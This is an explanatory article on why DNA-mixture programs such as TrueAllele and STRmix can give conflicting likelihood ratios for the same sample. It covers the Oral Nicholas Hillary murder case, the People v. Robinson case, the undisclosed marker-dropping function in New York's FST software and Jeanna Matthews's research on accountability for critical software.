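# Jeanna Matthews on conflicting DNA software results: TrueAllele, STRmix and accountability for critical software

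## How can two DNA programs give different answers about the same sample?

Jeanna Matthews is a computer scientist at Clarkson University in Potsdam, New York. In *When Trusted Black Boxes Don't Agree*, Matthews, Northup and colleagues (2020) asked what makes critical software improve when the people whose lives depend on its results are not its customers. Their main example was software that crime laboratories use to interpret mixed DNA. A laboratory may buy such a program to interpret more samples or help close more cases, and neither goal is the same as closing every case correctly. If a defendant reports a wrong result, everyone may assume he is guilty. Yet programs that do the same job can give different answers, as two did in the murder case against Oral Nicholas Hillary in Potsdam.

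The technique is called probabilistic genotyping. Software analyzes DNA, often mixed or scarce, and weighs possible genetic profiles by how well they explain the data. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) names TrueAllele and STRmix as the two leading programs. TrueAllele comes from Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company whose chief scientist is Mark Perlin. STRmix comes from New Zealand and Australia, and John Buckleton is one of its developers. According to STRmix's *Software Has Proven Highly Effective in Resolving Complex Mixed DNA Profiles*, 100 laboratories in the United States and more than 120 worldwide use the program, which has produced results in over 700,000 criminal cases. Cybergenetics counts over 1,400 case reports of its own across 48 states. That figure excludes cases handled by government laboratories that run TrueAllele themselves. In *TrueAllele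 helps over 700 agencies unlock hidden information from DNA evidence*, the company puts those at tens of thousands since 2001.

### From a swab to a row of peaks

A forensic DNA test examines about twenty places in the genome, called markers, where a short sequence repeats. The number of repeats varies from person to person. Each variant is called an allele, and analysts name it by its repeat count, so "12" means twelve repeats. Everyone has two alleles at each marker, one from each parent. A person might be 12,14, or 12,12 if both parents passed on the same allele.

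The laboratory copies the markers millions of times, labels the copies with fluorescent dye and sorts them by length to produce a chart of peaks. A peak's position shows which allele it represents, and its height, in relative fluorescence units (rfu), shows roughly how much of that allele the copying produced. When a sample contains plenty of DNA from only one person, the chart has one or two clean peaks per marker, and different laboratories reach the same profile.

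Results are harder to interpret when a sample contains very little DNA. A touched object may carry only tens of cells, so chance strongly affects which molecules get copied. A contributor's allele may be missing from the result, which is called drop-out, or an allele that no contributor has may appear, which is called drop-in. The copying process also sometimes produces a small false peak called stutter, usually one repeat shorter or longer than the real one. Stutter can look exactly like a real allele from someone who left very little DNA, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024) explains in its review of DNA mixture interpretation. The measurements also contain electronic noise, so laboratories set an analytical threshold, a height below which they ignore a peak. Costa, Figueiredo and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification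 of forensic genetic evidence*, describe this as a choice between the risk of discarding real alleles with a high threshold and the risk of treating noise as DNA with a low one.

The chart is even harder to read when the sample contains DNA from several people. Three alleles at one marker must come from at least two people, but four people who share alleles can produce the same three peaks. In casework nobody knows the true number of contributors, so the analyst estimates it and usually has to enter the estimate before the program can run.

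### What a likelihood ratio is

The programs report a likelihood ratio (LR):

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

Here E is the DNA data, Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis that the suspect contributed, and Hd is the defense's hypothesis that an unknown person did instead. The vertical bar means "if". An LR above 1 supports Hp and is called inclusionary, an LR below 1 supports Hd and is called exclusionary, and an LR of exactly 1 supports neither. Experts often report an LR below 1 as its reciprocal, so an "exclusionary 24" means an LR of 1/24.

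An LR of 1,000 means that the DNA data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if he did not. It does not mean that he is 1,000 times more likely to be guilty than innocent, or even that his DNA is probably there. A jury wants the probability of a hypothesis given the data, which the LR alone does not provide. NIST illustrates the difference with an old example, that nearly every cow has four legs but many four-legged animals are not cows. If 10,000 people, including the suspect, were equally likely to have left the DNA, the odds that he left it would start at 1 to 9,999. An LR of 1,000 would raise them to about 1 to 10, a probability of roughly 9%. Even if the DNA is certainly his, it may have reached the object innocently, since people shed DNA and carry other people's DNA around.

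An LR depends on assumptions, so it is not a measurement like a weight or a length. NIST concludes that for any given sample "there is no single, true likelihood ratio." A laboratory can mix DNA from known people and check whether a program's results support the right ones, but it has no correct figure to show whether the LR should have been a hundred or a million.

### One marker by hand

A small calculation, adapted from an example in *DNA commission of the International Society of Forensic Genetics* (Gill, Gusmão and colleagues, 2012), shows how much a result can depend on one assumption. The calculation is simplified and does not use either vendor's model.

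The evidence comes from one person and shows only allele 12. The suspect has alleles 12 and 14. Allele 12 makes up a tenth of the alleles in the population. There is no drop-in. Each copy of an allele drops out with probability D, so a 12,12 person loses both copies with probability D².

If the suspect left the DNA, his 12 allele was detected and his 14 allele dropped out. The numerator is the probability of this, D(1 − D).

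If an unknown person left it, there are two possibilities. He may be 12,12, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and at least one copy survived. Or he may have one 12 and some other allele, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the other allele dropped out. The denominator adds the two:

0.01(1 − D²) + 0.18D(1 − D)

For the same peak and the same suspect, the LR is about 0.84 when D is 0.01, which is mildly exclusionary, and about 3.4 when D is 0.1, which is inclusionary. It crosses 1 at a D of about 0.012. The suspect's missing 14 is hard to explain if drop-out is rare, so a 12,12 stranger fits better, but it is not very surprising if drop-out is common. An older shortcut, the "2p rule", would have given an LR of 5 here for any D, because it ignores the doubt about whether the suspect matches at all.

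In a model this simple, the LRs of separate markers multiply, so five markers like this one would give about 0.42 at the lower setting and about 490 at the higher one. Matthews and colleagues found that drop-out and another setting, theta, could also move results from one side of 1 to the other in a working program.

### Where the programs part

The review *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* reports that STRmix and EuroForMix, an open-source program, generally give likelihood ratios for mixtures within a factor of ten of each other. Larger differences occur mostly when there is little DNA or the mixture is difficult to interpret, because the results then depend more on each program's assumptions.

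One such assumption is how much of the chart to use. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, examined a federal drug case in which STRmix gave an exclusionary figure of 24 and TrueAllele gave one of at least 1.2 million. The two programs had used different data. The laboratory ran STRmix with a threshold of 40 rfu, which left 24 peaks at 14 markers. TrueAllele, which models background noise itself and needs no such threshold, used 210 peaks at 21 markers. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024), in a commentary on Thompson's article, ran STRmix on the same sample at a series of thresholds. The exclusionary figure was 3.35 at 90 rfu and 30.5 million at 20 rfu. They concluded that more data yielded more information. But a further drop to 10 rfu added 16 peaks and weakened the result to 4.8 million, and an LR cannot show whether the extra peaks were DNA or noise.

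Programs also differ in how they handle artifacts, the peaks that do not come from a contributor's alleles. STRmix requires the analyst to leave stutter peaks in the data and calculates how large each should be. LRmix Studio, a simpler program, works best if the analyst removes them first. EuroForMix allows either approach. Costa and colleagues describe these differences. An analyst may therefore remove a peak before using one program that another program would treat as probable stutter.

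Programs also differ in how they model peak heights. LRmix Studio uses only the presence or absence of alleles, whereas TrueAllele, STRmix and EuroForMix also use heights, which help to show which alleles came from the same person. Even programs that use heights can treat them differently. Buckleton, Susik and colleagues (2023), in *A diagnosis of the primary difference between EuroForMix and STRmix™*, traced one large difference in results to a single step. STRmix averages over the plausible values of unknown quantities, such as each person's share of the DNA. EuroForMix, as laboratories mostly use it, finds the best-fitting values separately for each hypothesis, so it can choose values that accommodate a suspect who did not contribute to the sample.

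Their most striking case was a deliberately difficult four-person mixture that looks like a three-person one. They tested it against a fictional person whose profile was a composite of the real contributors' alleles. EuroForMix's best fit had three roughly equal contributors when he was included in the mixture, but without him it had two in a ratio of about two to one and a third who contributed almost nothing. The resulting LR was about 1.5 million in favor of including him, while STRmix gave an LR of 1.7 billion in favor of excluding him. Three of the paper's authors develop STRmix, and the case is extreme, but it shows that the choice of statistical method can turn strong exclusion into strong inclusion.

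The number of contributors can matter nearly as much. Members of the STRmix group returned to the drug case in a 2023 letter, *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*. With a threshold of 25 rfu and the same peaks, STRmix gave an LR of 125,000 in favor of exclusion for two contributors, but only 20 for three. The letter explains that adding an unnecessary contributor tends to move LRs toward 1, and it finds no sign of a third person in this sample.

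The denominator of the LR also depends on the reference population, because a stranger is more likely to fit the data if the alleles are common. In the drug case, TrueAllele's figure ranged from 1.2 million to 16.7 million depending on the population used. A related setting, theta, allows for people in the same population sharing markers through common ancestry, which makes a chance resemblance more likely. In a two-marker example that NIST reproduces, raising theta from 0 to 0.01 cuts the LR from 2,895 to 1,144. If the alternative contributor is the suspect's untested brother instead of a stranger, the LR falls to 8.

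Finally, some programs calculate their answers by random sampling. STRmix cannot try every combination of profiles and peak heights, so it proposes combinations at random and samples more often from those that fit the data. Two runs on the same data will therefore differ somewhat, and Buckleton and colleagues say that precision is lowest for LRs below 1. The sampling may also occasionally fail to find the right combination. When Costa and colleagues ran 154 casework mixtures, STRmix returned an LR of zero for 17% of the two-person mixtures and 9% of the three-person ones. They gave failed sampling as one possible reason, and the other was that the mixture lacked some of the reference person's alleles.

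### Inputs, models and bugs

Most disagreements between DNA programs about the same sample are not software errors, at least as a programmer would use the term.

The programs can differ because people give them different input, such as a different threshold, number of contributors or population. Each program may then work as its designers intended. Different input seems to explain much of the gap in the drug case, since the gap shrank greatly when STRmix received more of the peaks. It probably does not explain all of the gap, because Thompson's marker-by-marker comparison also found differences in modeling, including a special procedure TrueAllele used to assign LRs at some markers.

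Even with the same inputs, two programs can give different answers because their designers made different assumptions about how DNA behaves or how to do the statistics, as with EuroForMix and STRmix. Designers can reasonably disagree about some of these assumptions, but others perform worse than the alternatives when scientists test them on samples from known people.

Only a coding error, where the program fails to do what its design requires, is a bug in the ordinary sense. The digital-rights group EFF notes that outsiders have rarely reviewed the code of DNA programs, but when they have, they have found mistakes that could implicate innocent people.

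A badly chosen threshold can hurt a defendant as much as a faulty line of code, and two conflicting LRs look the same whatever the cause. Each cause takes different evidence to identify. Rerunning both programs on matched inputs shows whether different inputs caused the conflict, and tests on known mixtures show which model performs better. To find a bug, someone usually needs the source code or the developer's records of past faults, and a reason to look for it.

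## What happened when TrueAllele and STRmix were used in the same case?

In the murder case against Oral Nicholas Hillary, the two programs' results came from different sets of laboratory data, about two years apart. A judge ruled on whether prosecutors could use the STRmix result at trial, but he did not decide which program was right.

### The fingernail sample

On October 24, 2011, someone strangled 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in the Potsdam apartment where he lived with his mother. Police suspected Hillary from the beginning. He was the mother's former boyfriend, had briefly lived with the family, and coached men's soccer at Clarkson, the university where Matthews teaches. Police testified that no fingerprints, witnesses, hair or tissue samples linked him to the crime (McKinley, 2016, *Potsdam Boy's Murder Case May Hinge on Minuscule DNA Sample From Fingernail*).

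The State Police crime laboratory tested dozens of DNA samples. Judge Felix Catena (2016) recounted in *The People of the State of New York against Oral Nicholas Hillary* that the laboratory excluded Hillary from every apartment sample it could compare with his DNA, except a mixture scraped from the fingernails of the boy's left hand. That mixture held too little genetic information to include or exclude him.

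Nearly all the DNA in the scrapings was the boy's own, and the dispute was over who had left the rest. Eckert (2016), in *Issues in Hillary DNA hearing could have nationwide "ripple effect," defense says*, reported that the disputed amount was 4 to 8 trillionths of a gram. One human cell contains about 6 trillionths of a gram of DNA.

### The TrueAllele results

In 2013 the State Police laboratory sent its fingernail data to Cybergenetics. Perlin (2016), in *Fighting for DNA Justice*, says that TrueAllele analyzed 26 tests and found that 95% of the DNA came from the victim and 5% from someone else, with "no statistical connection to Hillary." Cybergenetics suggested a test kit better suited to degraded DNA. In 2014 the laboratory sent nine more tests, done with a new kit and machine, and TrueAllele again found no connection.

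Finding no connection is weaker than exclusion. Catena called the TrueAllele results inconclusive, as did Peter Dumas, one of Hillary's lawyers, in a brief. Perlin later made a stronger claim in *Suspect-centric Bias in DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2018), writing that the 2014 analysis "showed Hillary wasn't there." None of these accounts gives an LR, which would show whether the data counted against Hillary's presence or provided little evidence either way. The earlier descriptions support only the conclusion that the data provided little evidence.

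The district attorney at the time, Nicole Duve, declined to charge Hillary, citing a lack of evidence. Her successor, Mary Rain, had promised to look at the crime again, and charged him in 2014.

### The STRmix results

In November 2015 William Fitzpatrick, a Syracuse district attorney who was helping Rain, emailed John Buckleton, the STRmix developer. Buckleton worked with the Institute of Environmental Science and Research (ESR), the New Zealand organization behind STRmix. Fitzpatrick wrote that the fingernail profile appeared consistent with a mixture of the victim's and the defendant's DNA, and asked for a statistical weight for that finding.

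Perlin dates the first STRmix report to December 7, 2015, and gives its LR as 10 million in favor of Hillary's presence. The figure depended heavily on forward stutter, an artifact one repeat longer than the real allele. There was so much more of the boy's DNA than the other person's that his stutter peaks could be as tall as the other person's real ones. When the analysts removed the possible forward stutter from the data, the LR fell to 10,000. In April 2016 they used a newer version of STRmix that models forward stutter. According to STRmix's *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*, Buckleton reported an LR of 526,000, with a lower bound of 335,000 to allow for uncertainty in the calculation.

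*Decoding Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (Matthews, Goldthwaite and Adams, 2020), a set of slides for a legal conference, also includes these figures, rounded and without the name of the case. One slide lists 10,000,000 with the possible artifacts treated as real alleles, 10,000 with them removed, and 300,000 with the newer version. It also lists the other program's result, "no statistical support for a match."

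TrueAllele gave no support for Hillary's presence, while STRmix gave what looked like strong support. These were not opposite answers, although people often describe the case that way. The first three STRmix figures for the same sample and suspect also differed from each other by up to a factor of a thousand.

Prosecutors also asked Buckleton for a random match probability, which measures how rare the observed profile is in the population. The result was 39 million, about 74 times the LR of 526,000. Like the 2p rule, this statistic does not account for the suspect's alleles that are missing from the evidence. Buckleton said that it overstated the evidence in this case, and testified that this weakness of the 2p rule had motivated him to build a probabilistic genotyping program.

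### Why the vendors disagree about the sample

Perlin attacked the STRmix analysis in *STRmix v. Buckleton* (Perlin, 2016), which Hillary's lawyers submitted to the court. Cybergenetics had worked on the case without pay, but Perlin still had an obvious commercial interest because STRmix is TrueAllele's main competitor. Buckleton was defending a program he had helped develop, and STRmix published its own account after losing the ruling.

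The vendors give different ratios of the boy's DNA to the other person's. Perlin's exhibit gives about 250 to 1 and his 2018 article gives 220 to 1, while STRmix's vendor gives approximately 100 to 1. All three are well above 25 to 1, which according to Perlin was the highest ratio tested in published STRmix validation studies.

After the defense raised this problem, STRmix's developers tested the program on ratios as extreme as 250 to 1. Perlin says that between 100 to 1 and 250 to 1, the LRs were around 100 whether or not the person had contributed DNA, and that none came near 10 million. If he is right, the tests give little reason to trust a large inclusionary LR from such a sample. STRmix's developers reply that the program's result was sensible for a profile with eleven alleles corresponding to Hillary's and none unexplained, and they cite sensitivity experiments with the same test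 kit.

The small foreign share is a problem for TrueAllele too. In *Transparency in DNA evidence* (Perlin, 2016), a talk to the US President's science advisers, Perlin cited a 2015 validation study that covered shares down to 1%. A ratio of 220 to 1 is a share of about 0.45%, which is below that range. TrueAllele had put the share at 5%, perhaps because it used different tests. STRmix's analysis used three copies of the sample that the laboratory had amplified separately, rather than the 26 tests that Cybergenetics received in 2013.

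The other main dispute is about the analytical threshold, which Buckleton set at 50 rfu. Perlin says this hid peaks between 30 and 50 rfu that would exclude Hillary, and that published STRmix validation studies had used 30. According to STRmix's response, 50 was the State Police laboratory's own validated threshold. Both statements can be true, because equipment and noise levels differ between laboratories.

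After the trial, Perlin published a set of STRmix runs that he attributes to defense scientists. An LR of 0 means exclusion.

| Threshold (rfu) | LR with ESR's choice of peaks | LR with stutter handled differently |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 15,500,000 | 69,200 |
| 60 | 250 | 1,660 |
| 70 | 30 | 51 |
| 80 | 0 | 9 |

Perlin told the President's advisers that the programs therefore didn't conflict, and that "STRmix conflicted with STRmix." The table shows that a small change in the threshold could reverse the result. Some of the extra peaks may have been noise, though, so the table doesn't show that 30 or 40 rfu was the right choice.

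The exclusions may also depend on the number of contributors. Perlin reports that STRmix's developers said, outside court, that they had run the data at 30 rfu and obtained an inclusionary LR, but only by assuming more contributors. If the sample contained DNA from only the boy and one other person, real peaks that neither the boy nor Hillary could explain would count strongly against Hillary being that person, but they would not if a third person had left them. At the hearing, as Eckert reported, Buckleton said that he saw no evidence of more than two people, though there could have been more. That makes it harder to attribute the low peaks to a third person.

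The claim that no alleles were unexplained means only that the boy and Hillary between them could account for every peak above 50 rfu. Some of Hillary's alleles were missing. Perlin says that at one marker, D16, none of Hillary's alleles appeared in any of the three tests. STRmix allows for alleles missing because of drop-out, which is plausible with so little DNA.

Hillary's lawyers also wanted to test STRmix independently before trial, but they and ESR disagree about why that did not happen. The Legal Aid Society in New York, which was helping to defend Hillary, says that its expert had agreed to ESR's nondisclosure terms and that lawyers were still reviewing the document. ESR says that the defense experts never signed and returned the agreements. The judge excluded the STRmix evidence before the two sides settled the matter.

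### The ruling

Catena held a hearing on July 25, 2016. New York courts use the Frye test, which asks whether the relevant scientists generally accept a technique as reliable. On August 26, Catena ruled that STRmix passed. The state's Commission on Forensic Science had approved its use, and another New York court had accepted it. He held that doubts about extreme ratios and tiny amounts of DNA affected how much weight the evidence deserved but did not by themselves make it inadmissible, so Perlin's argument about the ratio was not why he excluded the STRmix results.

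Catena then asked whether the prosecution had shown that Buckleton applied the technique properly in this case. STRmix needs six settings specific to the laboratory that produced the data. The State Police laboratory had never internally validated STRmix by testing it on samples processed there, so Buckleton had to find substitutes. He used the laboratory's stutter data, which he testified "did not serve the purpose." He set the drop-in rate to zero because the laboratory had no rate to give him, and Catena noted that a higher rate would have helped Hillary. Buckleton acknowledged all this, testifying that validation in the laboratory was best practice and that without it he could either do the next best thing or do nothing.

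Prosecutors argued that the laboratory did not need its own validation because ESR, which ran the program, had done one. Catena disagreed and excluded the STRmix results because ESR had used its own data for the validation. He also excluded the random match probability as unreliable and unduly prejudicial. The State Police laboratory was authorized to produce data for TrueAllele, but Catena made no finding that TrueAllele's result was correct.

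The laboratory had validated a threshold of 50 rfu for its own work, but nobody had tested how STRmix performed with that laboratory's data at either 50 or 30 rfu. Such tests could have shown which of the disputed thresholds worked better, though perhaps not at ratios this extreme.

Prosecutors asked for another chance, saying they had been unable to present their evidence on this point. Catena (2016) refused in September, in a second ruling in *The People of the State of New York against Oral Nicholas Hillary*. He noted that he had questioned them about internal validation on August 16 and 17 and had then accepted another affidavit from Buckleton. Nobody disputed that the validation was missing.

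Hillary chose a trial without a jury, and Catena acquitted him on September 28. Cybergenetics' *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016) presents the acquittal as proof that STRmix is inadequate, while STRmix's vendor emphasizes the finding that scientists generally accept its program. The court heard no DNA evidence at trial, so the verdict supports neither vendor's account of the sample.

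### From the case to the research project

In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) published a report on forensic science. PCAST called probabilistic genotyping a major improvement on purely subjective methods, but warned that different programs can give different results for the same mixture, and cited the Hillary case in a footnote. It wanted several groups unconnected with the developers to test the programs on a wide range of mixtures and find their limits.

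ProPublica's *Where traditional DNA testing fails, algorithms take over* reported that both developers objected. Perlin said that PCAST could not impose a new rule of independent authorship on peer-reviewed science. Buckleton argued that internal validation by the laboratories using STRmix should be proof enough, but he lacked that evidence in the Hillary case.

Matthews acted on PCAST's call with a project funded by a 2018–19 grant from the Brown Institute for Media Innovation, which Stanford and Columbia run. North Country Now reported the grant as $75,000. The Brown Institute's project description, *Decoding Differences in DNA Forensic Software*, opens with the Hillary case and asks "why, when, and by how much" such programs differ. It describes one program as incriminating a suspect and another as absolving him, which overstates TrueAllele's result.

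The team had close ties to Hillary's defense. Dan Krane, a biologist, had testified for him, and Jessica Goldthwaite of Legal Aid was one of his lawyers. Nathan Adams worked at Forensic Bioinformatics, a consulting company Krane co-founded. All three knew the problem first-hand, but they also had professional reasons to look for weaknesses in prosecution evidence.

### A different kind of conflict

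The 2020 paper by Matthews and colleagues uses People v. Robinson as its example from real casework and doesn't mention Hillary. In 1994 a jury in Queens, New York, convicted Michael Robinson of murdering his estranged wife. Decades later, he obtained DNA testing of scrapings from her fingernails.

This time both programs' results favored exclusion. New York City's crime laboratory used STRmix in 2018 and obtained an exclusionary figure of 666, which the laboratory called uninformative. TrueAllele's exclusionary figures, from 2019, ranged from 1.18 trillion to 78.1 trillion depending on the reference population. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele helps Michael Robinson clear his name after thirty years* (2023) says that both programs analyzed the same data. TrueAllele's figures were about 1.8 billion to 117 billion times as large as the STRmix figure.

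The laboratory later ran STRmix again with a more complete DNA profile of the victim and obtained an exclusionary 1,980. That narrowed the gap only slightly, to between about 600 million and 39 billion. But the threefold change in the LR was enough to change the laboratory's report from saying that the result was uninformative to saying that it supported excluding Robinson.

In 2023 the New York Appellate Division threw out the conviction and ordered a new trial. In its decision, *People v Robinson*, the court treated it as undisputed that the scrapings contained male DNA and that it was not Robinson's. The decision cites no LR from either program. By then the question was whether the DNA evidence might have changed the verdict, given that the only eyewitness was 88 and had badly impaired vision.

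When programs disagree about which side the DNA evidence supports, a court does not know which result to follow. Tests on mixtures from known people can show how often each program supports the wrong side, although even a good program will sometimes do so by chance. In Robinson's case, the results supported the same side, and the question was how much confidence the data justified. A program that always supports the right side can still greatly exaggerate or understate the strength of the evidence.

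Checking the strength of a program's LRs requires calibration, which means comparing the LRs with how often known contributors and non-contributors receive them. If the LRs are correct, contributors should get an exclusionary LR of 666 or stronger no more than once in 666 comparisons on average, which a laboratory can test. They should get an exclusionary 1.18 trillion or stronger no more than once in 1.18 trillion comparisons, far more than any laboratory could run, so relying on a figure that large means trusting the model beyond the range where anyone can test it directly.

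## What did Matthews and her co-authors test, find and recommend?

The team's argument grew out of the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program written by New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, whose laboratory tests DNA in the city's criminal cases. The laboratory said it had used FST in 1,350 cases over about six years, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *DNA lab techniques, 1 pioneered in New York, now under fire* (2017). For most of that time, nobody outside the laboratory knew that the program sometimes discarded part of the evidence.

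### The undisclosed function in FST

The laboratory began using FST in casework on April 7, 2011. The next day the program returned a negative LR, which is impossible because an LR is one probability divided by another. Chun (2023), ruling in the Brooklyn murder case *People v Burrus*, recounts the laboratory's explanation. A programmer making unrelated changes had deleted a couple of words from a line of code, and FST had then used the wrong drop-out rates for some amounts of DNA. The laboratory restored the code and added a safeguard that made FST ignore any marker where the population frequencies of the detected alleles added up to 0.97 or more.

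The sum gets that high when a mixture shows most of the common alleles at a marker. FST checked the sum for four populations (Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic). Buckleton and Curran (2020) explain in *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* that FST dropped the marker if the sum reached the limit in any one population. The software did not warn the analyst when this happened.

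Ignoring a marker has the same effect as giving it a likelihood ratio (LR) of 1. This usually removes some of the evidence for including a true contributor or excluding a non-contributor, so the overall LR tends to move toward 1 in both cases.

The laboratory did not report the change to the state Commission on Forensic Science, which had approved FST a few months earlier. It also refused for years to let defense experts see the code, even under a protective order, until a federal judge ordered access in 2016. Nathaniel Adams and other defense analysts then reran one of the laboratory's validation samples, taken from a pen, and got a different LR from the one in the validation records. They traced the difference to the new function. Buckleton, Bright and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing*, give Adams's LRs for the three markers that FST had dropped: 0.53,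 3.13 and 1.33. Their product is about 2.2, so dropping them cut the sample's overall LR by more than half, which would have helped a defendant.

In 2019, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues measured the effect more widely in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* by running FST with and without the function on the 439 mixtures that the laboratory had used to validate the program. The function dropped data in 104 mixtures (23.7%). It changed the verbal rating of the evidence, such as "moderate" or "strong" support, in 36 of 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed DNA. Three contributors changed from inclusion to exclusion, and one changed from exclusion to inclusion.

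The team then chose 40 of the affected mixtures and compared each with 700 people who had not contributed to it, making 28,000 comparisons. The function tended to raise these people's LRs, which is the skew toward false inclusion that the paper reports. There were 23 false inclusions both with and without the function, though not the same 23. With the function, the false inclusions were somewhat stronger, and the number rated "moderate" or higher rose from five to nine.

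Under cross-examination in the Burrus case, Matthews agreed that the function favored neither side overall on the laboratory's validation data. That overall balance does not help a person whom the function wrongly includes, and he would have had no way to learn that FST had dropped data in his case.

The laboratory's assistant director, Eugene Lien, swore in 2017 that the change "did not affect the methodology of the program" and therefore needed no approval. Craig O'Connor, who also became an assistant director there, testified that the laboratory had rerun some validation samples and tested 1,246 non-contributor profiles after the change. He said the 2019 results resembled what the laboratory had seen. LRs moved slightly up or down, and nearly all non-contributors stayed well below 1. When defense organizations complained in 2017, the state's DNA subcommittee found no merit in the complaint.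 By then the laboratory had moved to STRmix for new cases. It said it switched because it wanted more modern technology, not because it doubted the accuracy of its earlier software, according to Duke Law's *Two techniques used by NYC Chief Medical Examiners Office to analyze DNA* (2017).

STRmix's developers also examined the function. Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues (2020) built a near clone of FST for *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool* and applied it to three-person mixtures with five or six alleles at a marker. On average, dropping a marker favored the defense when there were six alleles and the prosecution when there were five. Dropping usually favored suspects with rare alleles but often worked against those with common ones. Buckleton and colleagues concluded that the function did not systematically help the prosecution. They largely agreed with Matthews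 that the 2019 results showed lower LRs for many contributors and higher ones for non-contributors, and called this effect undesirable but apparently small.

The deleted words were an ordinary bug, but the function was a deliberate choice, and Buckleton doubted that it was necessary. He testified that allele frequencies had not caused the negative LR and that the laboratory's other changes had fixed it. The 2019 paper found no sign that the laboratory meant to disadvantage defendants, but criticized it for a careless repair that nobody outside could check.

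### Why faults might persist

In their 2020 paper, Matthews and colleagues used this history to make a general argument about incentives. All complex software has bugs, and finding them costs money. A phone maker has a reason to pay, because customers who run into bugs can complain or buy a different phone. A defendant hurt by a wrong DNA result is not the customer and cannot switch to another product, and people may discount his complaint because they assume he is guilty. An outside expert cannot investigate for him if the developer keeps the program secret. A fault can therefore last for years if it causes the laboratory no trouble.

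The FST affair is good evidence for the part about secrecy, since the function became known only after a court order. It is weaker evidence about commercial vendors, because FST had no outside customers. Matthews and colleagues accept that a company may have more ability and incentive to improve its product than a laboratory. Customers do catch some faults. In 2014 a laboratory in Queensland, Australia, noticed that STRmix gave slightly different LRs for the same person in a single run and in a database search. Buckleton and colleagues say that STRmix released a correction within two weeks and that Queensland issued new statements in 23 cases. The laboratory found the fault because it had two figures that should have matched, whereas a defendant usually sees only one.

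This is why disagreement between programs matters to the argument. If two programs that courts trust give conflicting results, the conflict points to a possible error in at least one of them, and nobody can dismiss it as a guilty defendant's excuse.

In at least one clear case, comparing programs has exposed an error. Some of the developers of STRmix and EuroForMix compared their programs on DNA mixtures from known people. For one true contributor to a four-person mixture, STRmix gave an LR of about 6 × 10¹⁹, while EuroForMix gave an exclusionary LR of 56. The programs differed most at a marker where the contributor's two alleles were clearly visible. EuroForMix's main developer, Øyvind Bleka, then found and corrected a coding error. In a test on 13 four-person mixtures, the correction changed 9 of the 52 LRs for true contributors by a factor of more than a thousand.

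Buckleton and colleagues think that testing EuroForMix alone would also have exposed the error, because the false exclusion would have stood out. That is plausible for a laboratory mixture, where the tester knows who contributed. In casework, the exclusion might have looked ordinary without the second result.

However, comparing programs would probably not have exposed the function in FST. The function changed the verbal rating in only 115 of the 28,000 non-contributor comparisons, and programs with different models often differ by more than that. Adams found it because he ran what should have been the same program on the same sample and expected the same answer. Detecting small faults may require that kind of repeat test, and explaining the result may require access to the code.

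### The three-program experiment

For the 2020 paper, the team compared FST with two open-source programs, LRmix and EuroForMix. They did not test TrueAllele or STRmix, so the experiment cannot explain the results in the Hillary or Robinson cases or show how often those two programs conflict.

They used the same 439 two- and three-person mixtures as before. The laboratory had made these from blood, cheek swabs and objects that several people had handled, such as a pen or a computer mouse. It knew the contributors, although some of the objects also carried other people's DNA. It had released the data only after litigation, and on paper, so the defense team had to scan the pages and transcribe part of them.

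The team wrote software to run the programs automatically and obtained about 1,200 LRs for contributors and 336,000 for non-contributors. They ran each program with its default settings, then adjusted LRmix and EuroForMix to resemble FST as closely as possible. An exact match was difficult because FST uses a separate drop-out rate for each marker and varies it from case to case, whereas LRmix's ordinary interface accepts one rate for the whole case. Clarkson University hosts a page with the team's data, conversion scripts and modified programs. The team also discloses there that a bug affected one of its datasets, where part of the non-contributor run used contributors by mistake, and supplies a corrected file.

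On average, all three programs gave contributors LRs above 1 and non-contributors LRs below 1. For non-contributors, LRmix was more exclusionary than FST, especially with its default settings, and EuroForMix was more inclusionary than FST. The contributor averages followed the same pattern with smaller gaps. Every difference between two programs' averages was statistically significant.

The team also reported an F statistic, which compares the variation between the programs' averages with the variation within each program's results. It was over 8,000 with the default settings and under 100 with the matched settings.

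Next they varied two settings in LRmix. Raising the drop-out rate made the results more inclusionary, and raising theta made them more exclusionary. Changing either setting could move the contributors' average from one side of 1 to the other.

Finally, they looked up the same LRs on two official scales that turn numbers into words for a jury. New York's laboratory called support "limited" for LRs from 1 to 10, "moderate" up to 100, "strong" up to 1,000 and "very strong" above that. The other scale came from the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM), an FBI group that writes guidelines for laboratories. Matthews later testified that New York's wording was sometimes stronger, so that a result SWGDAM would label "moderate" could become "strong". A jury could therefore hear the same evidence described differently even when nobody disputed the number.

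### How much the results show

Matthews and her colleagues took the large F statistic as a sign of a fundamental difference between the programs. The experiment's design supports a weaker conclusion, though the points that follow are inferences from that design and the team does not raise them.

With hundreds of thousands of results, even a tiny gap between averages is statistically significant, and the F statistic grows with the number of results. If the reported figures refer to the non-contributors, with about 336,000 results per program, an F of 8,000 means that the choice of program accounts for roughly 1.6% of the variation in the LRs on a logarithmic scale. An F of 100 means about 0.02%. Nearly all the rest comes from differences between the mixtures and between the people compared with them. The programs can still conflict greatly in individual cases when these shares are small, but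 we can't tell from the averages how many such cases there were.

The fall in F also suggests that differences between the programs' default settings caused much of the original gap. The remaining gap could come from the models, imperfect matching of settings or bugs, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

The 336,000 results are not independent either, because they all come from the same 439 mixtures. Since each program analyzed the same mixtures, the team could have paired the results and counted how often two programs put the same person on opposite sides of 1. That count would matter more to a court than the team's comparison of averages.

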